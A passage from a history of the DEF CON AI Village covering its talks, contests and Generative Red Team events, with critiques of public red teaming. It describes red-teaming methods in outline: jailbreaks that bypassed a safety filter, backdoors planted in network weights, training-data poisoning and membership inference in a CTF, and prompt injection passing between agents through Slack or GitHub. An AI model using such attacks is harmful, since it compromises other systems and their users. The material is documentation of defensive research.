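CALDERA and Deep Exploit both chose among techniques that people had already written. By 2026 AI models were also finding new vulnerabilities, and S&P Global's *Black Hat and DEF CON Security Conferences* (2026) reported fears that Anthropic's model Mythos would lead to the disclosure of more vulnerabilities than anyone could fix. Phishers can now imitate a person's face and voice during a live call, and a security company planned to demonstrate this at the 2026 village, according to Bishop Fox's *AI Village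 at DEF CON 34* (2026).

### The two panels

Delta Zero moderated the panel "(Responsible?) Offensive Machine Learning". The AI Village programme mentioned deepfakes, political impersonation and attacks that distract self-driving cars. The questions listed there were what "Max Evil" would look like in machine learning, what ethical limits apply to researching and using such attacks, which weaknesses cause the most incidental damage, and what anyone could do about it.

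DeepPhish illustrates the ethical problem. Cyxtera could retrain its detector against the attack only because its researchers had built the attack first. But explaining such a method in public also teaches it to phishers, who may use it before other companies have fixed their detectors. The case for publishing is stronger when defenders can respond quickly, as Cyxtera seems to have done.

The second panel was about malware analysis. According to its abstract, malware classification was one of the most successful uses of machine learning in security. The panellists were to discuss the state of the art, the biggest challenges, the future of the field, how human experts could help and where to put them "into the loop". Bajpai and Brandon had each given one possible answer to the question about experts in their talks, which was to use software to pick out what deserved attention and have a person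 judge it. There doesn't seem to be a public recording of either panel, so the panellists' positions are unclear.

Endgame had also announced a discussion of the recent report on the malicious use of AI, but that discussion isn't on the village's list. The organizers may have dropped it or merged it into the panel on offensive machine learning, which had much the same subject.

### García's workshop and the exhibits

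Endgame had advertised introductory workshops, but the list has only one, on defence. Sebastian García of the Czech Technical University planned to teach people to read network traffic and build a working detection model in two hours. He supplied recordings of real people using their computers normally while attackers broke into the machines and infected them with malware.

Participants worked in teams, which had to understand the traffic, label it, and choose which of its features to give a model, such as how long a connection lasted. They could then build the model in Python with any tools they liked and test it against every other model in the room. García wanted them to learn why machine learning is "so difficult and so useful". He also thought that new software had made models easy to create but that good datasets were still hard to get, much as Genz had found.

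Besides Deep Exploit, the list has two exhibits. Evan Yang of Intel showed a free service for security researchers who struggled to build their own classifiers. They could give it data, such as a log of a program's activity, and get a model after a few clicks. The other exhibit was unrelated to security. An IBM engineer who performed as dj beep code showed a program that composed music in seconds.

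Endgame had also promised an exhibit on its malware dataset EMBER. The list does not include the exhibit, but this could be an omission, so it is uncertain whether visitors saw it.

### Bias learned from language

Aylin Caliskan, a computer scientist at George Washington University, gave the only talk on social bias, using Google Translate as her example. The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean either "he" or "she", but the service translated "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire" as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse". English distinguishes the two, so the service filled in each pronoun based on patterns in its training text.

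Caliskan had previously worked on privacy attacks, including a way to identify anonymous programmers from their coding style. The translation problem, by contrast, involved no attacker. She examined language models trained on billions of sentences from the web and measured the associations they had learned, which she had found to resemble human biases. She also saw the models as a way to study society, because they record how people write.

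Caliskan wrote in her abstract that she would prove that machines trained on such text "inevitably" inherit society's biases. Her measurements are good evidence that the models she tested did, but they can't show that this is inevitable, since a developer might change the training text or correct the model afterwards.

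## From one weekend to a yearly venue

The village returned at DEF CON 27 in August 2019 and has run at every DEF CON since. Delta Zero was still in charge of selecting talks in 2019. In AI Village's recording of that year's opening remarks, the organizers asked visitors for ideas and thanked the volunteers in blue shirts, who had made videos and set up the demonstrations.

Deepfakes had been one topic on a panel in 2018. In 2019 they had their own talks and panel, and there was a keynote on misinformation, according to AI Village's programme for that year. Older subjects also continued, including backdoors in neural networks. Walter Scheirer spoke about planting one by changing a network's weights, which is close to what Norwitz had done in "StuxNNet".

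In 2020 the conference moved online because of the pandemic and took the name "Safe Mode". The village's pages for 2021 and 2022 also have that label, probably left over from 2020. DEF CON 29 in 2021 was hybrid, according to Order of the Overflow's *DC CTF 2021 Finals* (2021). The AI Village (2022) schedule also dates the conference's Friday to 11 August, which was a Thursday in 2022.

### Between conferences

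The community stayed active for the rest of the year through a journal club, a blog and a chat server. The journal club discussed research papers, and the AI Village (2020) schedule lists two live sessions, one on Fawkes, a defence against facial recognition, and one on exploitable bugs in machine learning software, which Kang Li had warned about in 2018. On the blog, members explained adversarial examples to beginners. The chat was on Slack in 2019 and had moved to Discord by 2021, when the Friday and Saturday online programmes each ended with an open discussion there.

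The village has no membership form, and people join by turning up and helping, according to AI Village's *Community*. Lauren Putvin, who gave a talk on data analysis in 2019, leads the volunteer steering committee. AI Village's leadership page also lists two Google employees, Ravin Kumar and Emanuel Gawrieh, and the 2026 programme calls Gawrieh a co-chair. The leadership page lists Cattell as founder and head of one project, although his biography there still describes him as running the village. How they divide the work is unclear.

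### From talks to contests

The first edition had a contest with about 50 questions, and in García's workshop teams were to test their models against each other. The organizers later emphasized such activities much more. In *AI Village at DEF CON 29*, a notice posted by Dark Tangent (2021), the village called hands-on activities its main focus. Visitors would generate realistic faces and attack a résumé-screening program that discriminated against applicants.

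The longest-running contest was the machine learning evasion competition, in which players altered malware to get it past malware classifiers. Hyrum Anderson, who had been on the 2018 malware panel, ran it with Zoltan Balazs and others. Cattell wrote in AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* that the village hosted the contest's announcement every year the contest ran. He considered the participation excellent "but not broad", because players needed to know both machine learning and reverse engineering.

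The algorithmic bias bounty of 2021 required a different kind of expertise and addressed a subject that only one talk had covered in 2018. Security companies had long paid bounties to people who reported software bugs, and in 2018 Amit Elazari had proposed doing the same for harmful algorithms. Rumman Chowdhury, who led an ethics team at Twitter, announced the company's bounty at the village on Friday and presented the winners on Sunday, according to the AI Village (2021) schedule. In NVIDIA's *Strength in Numbers*, Cattell called it the first time a company had given the public access to its model for scrutiny.

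In 2022 the village and NVIDIA's AI red team held a month-long capture the flag contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. It had 22 challenges and $25,000 in prizes. More than 3,000 people from over 70 countries took part, according to NVIDIA's *Improving Machine Learning Security Skills at a DEF CON Competition*. Most of them probably never visited the village, since Kaggle already had a large audience of data scientists.

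One challenge required membership inference, working out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Players could only send images to a classifier and see its outputs. The training images showed the characters D3FC0N, and anyone who identified them had the flag. Some players changed pixels at random until the classifier responded strongly. Others guessed that the organizers had used a standard collection of handwritten characters and tried images from it.

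Nobody solved the challenge "Crop2" in time. The organizers had poisoned a model that crops images, and players had to reconstruct the poisoned training image from the model and one example. There were more than 800 billion possibilities. After the contest, the organizers hinted that the colours came from the default palette of a common plotting program, which cut the number to hundreds of thousands. One player, who had been trying 16 million colours when only nine were needed, solved the challenge within hours of the hints.

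Cattell had also written easy mathematics challenges to teach hackers some basic tools. But by 2022 he saw a growing number of machine learning people learning about security, and still few people from the security culture who knew machine learning.

### The first Generative Red Team

The idea for a bigger event came from a demonstration at DEF CON 30 in 2022. Cattell set up two image generators, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion, and showed visitors how to break them. Each pixel these models produce depends only on a limited square of pixels around it. If someone requests a picture much larger than the model was built for, distant parts no longer influence each other, and too many of them turn into fingers. Visitors also tested the models for racial and gender bias. One of them, Rachel See, typed "good nurses" and got an image unsuitable for work. Cattell considered this the biggest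 risk of generative AI, because a child could type the same words.

These visitors were learning something about models without first studying machine learning. Cattell started planning a public red-teaming contest, at first for image generators. The organizers later switched to text because disturbing images affect people more than text does. They also needed DEF CON's permission, since players would deliberately produce content that broke the conference's code of conduct.

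ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and nearly ended the plan. People published its failures without warning OpenAI first, and the lawyers and communications staff at AI companies expected the village to do the same. By the end of January 2023 the organizers had decided to cancel. Austin Carson, the founder of the non-profit SeedAI, then offered to make it happen. He held a trial at the South by Southwest festival in March with 30 community college students. The White House science office became interested, and then the companies did too.

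The Generative Red Team (GRT) took place at DEF CON 31 in August 2023. AI Village organized it with SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that Chowdhury co-founded. The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, and Scale AI built the testing platform. According to the organizers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people took part. They averaged about 74 messages each. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), Alan Mislove of the White House science office called it the first public event of its kind.

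Each player had 50 minutes at a locked-down laptop and chose from about 20 challenges (accounts of the exact number differ). One was to make a model invent a US law, or misstate a real one, in a way that could be disproved with Wikipedia. Others were to make it produce bad arithmetic, political misinformation or bias against a demographic group.

Losey spent most of his session getting a model to make a false political statement, then ran out of time on the legal challenge. He thought the contest was too controlled. Players could look things up only on Wikipedia, and they didn't know which model they were attacking, whereas real attackers study a system first. He worried that the results would make the models seem safer than they were. The organizers had agreed in their negotiations with the companies to hide the models' names, so they may not have had much choice.

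The login system worked poorly on the crowded conference network, and Scale's hurried repair put players' email addresses and passwords into URLs, which ended up in security logs. Cattell wrote that the passwords were quickly removed from the logs.

He also found that conversations averaged 10.29 turns overall, but only 8.68 in the submissions that judges accepted. He recommended limiting turns in easier challenges, so that players would try many separate ideas instead of continuing one conversation until it worked.

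### Why one bad answer wasn't enough

The second Generative Red Team, GRT2, at DEF CON 32 in August 2024, had a single target, the Allen Institute for AI's open language model OLMo, together with WildGuard, a second model meant to filter out harmful requests and answers. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), which Cattell and several of the judges co-wrote, is the fullest account. It records 495 participants and 200 reports.

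In 2023 a player won points for a single bad answer. That is weak evidence, because a language model's answers are partly random and everyone expects some of them to be wrong. Suppose a filter misses 2 percent of harmful prompts, which its makers have openly admitted. If a player tries 100 such prompts, and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

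The player will probably have something to show, but nobody will learn anything new about the filter. A useful report would show that the filter misses far more than 2 percent of a particular kind of prompt.

The GRT2 organizers therefore asked players for flaws, meaning unexpected behaviour outside the purpose and limits that a model's designers had stated. Players needed such a statement to work from, so the organizers wrote a new model card for OLMo, a document describing what the model was for and how well it performed. They deliberately made the card's claims too ambitious, to give players plenty to attack. Judges considered whether a flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model card. The software logged every prompt and answer, so players couldn't report a few failures and hide a much larger number of successes.

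At first, most players instead sent in single jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards by disguising what the user wants, and the judges sent most reports back. During the first day, the judges added a $50 bounty for interesting single prompts and kept $500 for systematic flaws. Players could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying the small bounty for jailbreaks.

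One player, a security engineer, was annoyed when the judges at first rejected his single prompts, and again when they stopped paying for single jailbreaks. After several talks with the judges, he learned to show that an attack worked in general, and he won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He earned $2,350, nearly a third of the $7,400 that McGregor and colleagues reported paying out, and they believed he would have given up without the early $50 payments. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* gives the total payout as $7,850, paid to 48 people.

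A policy researcher ignored the filter and read the model card, which could be taken to mean that OLMo was suitable for giving legal advice. The researcher showed that OLMo readily gave such advice, sometimes with invented information. The judges changed the card to rule out that use, though the warning helps only people who read it. The danger was realistic, since lawyers had already submitted court papers with cases invented by chatbots.

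The judges also discovered a mistake in their set-up. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system asked OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. OLMo could still answer, so jailbreaks were easier than they should have been. Some attacks may therefore have succeeded because of how the organizers had connected the two models, and players had no way of knowing this.

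McGregor and colleagues recommended that companies list what a model is approved for as well as what it must not do. They also recommended finding judges with the right expertise, because each report was a small scientific argument that needed something like peer review. Finally, they wanted a tool for labeling answers as harmful or harmless, because players without one had to describe their results in free text.

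### Criticism of public red teaming

The organizers wrote in AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* that their first event "did not lead to the discovery of unknown flaws" or to insights into improving the models. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* noted that the official report on the 2023 results didn't claim to establish how common the failures were. That would have been hard to measure, since people who are trying to make a chatbot fail are not a representative sample of its users.

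The *Almanack* titled its chapter on the village "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". The editors argued that a collection of great hacks had not made any system secure. In an essay for the chapter, Cattell wrote that public red teaming of an AI model was "not possible" at the time, because the documents describing what models should do were fragmented and the tests behind them were inadequate.

Cattell's solution was a permanent system for reporting flaws, because no company or government team could think of every use of a model in advance. Ordinary software has had a shared catalogue of vulnerabilities, called CVE, since 1999, and companies have programmes for receiving reports from strangers. Cattell wanted the same for AI, and he wanted people to be able to report flaws in the evaluations, which are the standard tests of a model, as well.

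In a 2024 talk at another Las Vegas conference, summarized by tl;dr sec, he also complained of new "AI red teamers" who didn't know the field's history, and argued that testing for bias or stopping a chatbot from saying bad things wasn't really red teaming. By that definition, much of his own 2023 contest wouldn't count. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the same confusion over the term. Most security people at DEF CON still took it to mean breaking into networks, while in the AI Village it usually meant typing prompts.

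The best defence of the 2023 event is its large public audience. The event's official report, quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, argued that harms such as bias depend on context, and that such an audience supplies more context than a small team. Cattell had run into this problem at a trial at Howard University, where he couldn't grade some submissions because he lacked the cultural background. Chowdhury told CyberScoop that the organizers were trying to deal with the complex ways the technology interacts with people.

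This is a good reason to invite a wide range of people, but it doesn't make their findings usable. GRT2 produced more usable findings. It led to a corrected model card and uncovered jailbreaks that OLMo's developers hadn't accounted for. Cattell also thought that some players had written better security evaluations than the existing ones, though he gave no measurements. These results are modest for a weekend's work by 495 people, but developers can act on them.

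### The third Generative Red Team

GRT2 had exposed a deeper problem with the evaluations behind the model card. The organizers had assumed they were accurate, then found that faulty ones could give false assurance. An evaluation is a set of inputs with code that checks the model's answers. If the inputs leave out an important kind of request, or the code marks bad answers as good, an unsafe model can pass.

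For DEF CON 33 in August 2025, the village therefore planned GRT3 as a hackathon in which people would attack the evaluations themselves. It planned to provide several models, each with its own card, and offer bounties for showing that an evaluation was incomplete or wrong. In its announcement, the village wrote that "AI red teaming is broken" and complained that the findings of earlier events had come in formats that companies couldn't use at scale.

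It is unclear whether GRT3 ever took place. In September 2026, more than a year after the planned date, its page still had a notice that it would run online "in about a month". The village doesn't seem to have published any results, and its summary page for the three events lists no outcome for this one.

### AI agents at DEF CON 34

By August 2026 the village's main subject was AI agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can act on their own. Its programme for DEF CON 34 had 34 posters, six fireside chats, two competitions and live deepfake demonstrations, and the conference's own stages hosted 12 related sessions. Most of the village's programme was about how AI systems fail under attack, whereas most presentations in 2018 had been about using AI for security work.

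Posters were new to the village. Its call for posters asked for attacks on agents and welcomed negative results and reproductions, failed or successful. Cattell's talk on stickers would have fit that call. Many of the posters dealt with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. The instructions arrived through phone calls, Slack messages, product descriptions and the logs that security teams monitor.

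In a poster, Utku Yildirim and Ozgun Kultekin asked whether an attack could spread from one agent to another. Agents often read from and write to the same systems, such as Slack or GitHub. According to their abstract in AI Village's *Poster Archive*, the danger is that text controlled by an attacker passes through one agent into a shared system, where a second agent reads it and acts on it with its own permissions. The attacker would never have to contact the second agent. Another poster, by Rita Sabri, was about people who approve an agent's actions without really checking them.

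In the main competition, HalCTF, teams of up to five built and uploaded an agent that had to break into practice systems and collect flags without their help. Every agent used the same central model service, so nobody could win by buying better hardware. AI Village's *HalCTF* calls it the first competition of its kind, which is debatable because the US research agency DARPA had already held a contest at DEF CON in 2024 in which teams' automated systems found 22 planted vulnerabilities and fixed 15. But those systems also had to repair software, whereas HalCTF agents only attacked. Beginners could try the other competition, in which language models played Pokémon.

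According to AI Village's *Bruce Schneier's DEF CON 34 Fireside Chat is now available!*, the organizers were still preparing write-ups of both competitions after the event and offered to bring them to other conferences. Of the six chats, they managed to record only the one with Schneier, a well-known security writer.

The village's description of itself has changed less than its programme. In 2018 it described itself as a place for experts to learn about and discuss the use and misuse of AI in security. On its home page, it now describes itself as a community that educates the world on "the use and abuse" of AI in security and privacy. Its mission statement adds that it wants to include policy makers and get more people with a "hacker mindset" to assess machine learning systems, which the bias bounty and the Generative Red Teams tried to do. The statement doesn't mention cutting through marketing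 hype, which Endgame had given as a reason for the first edition.
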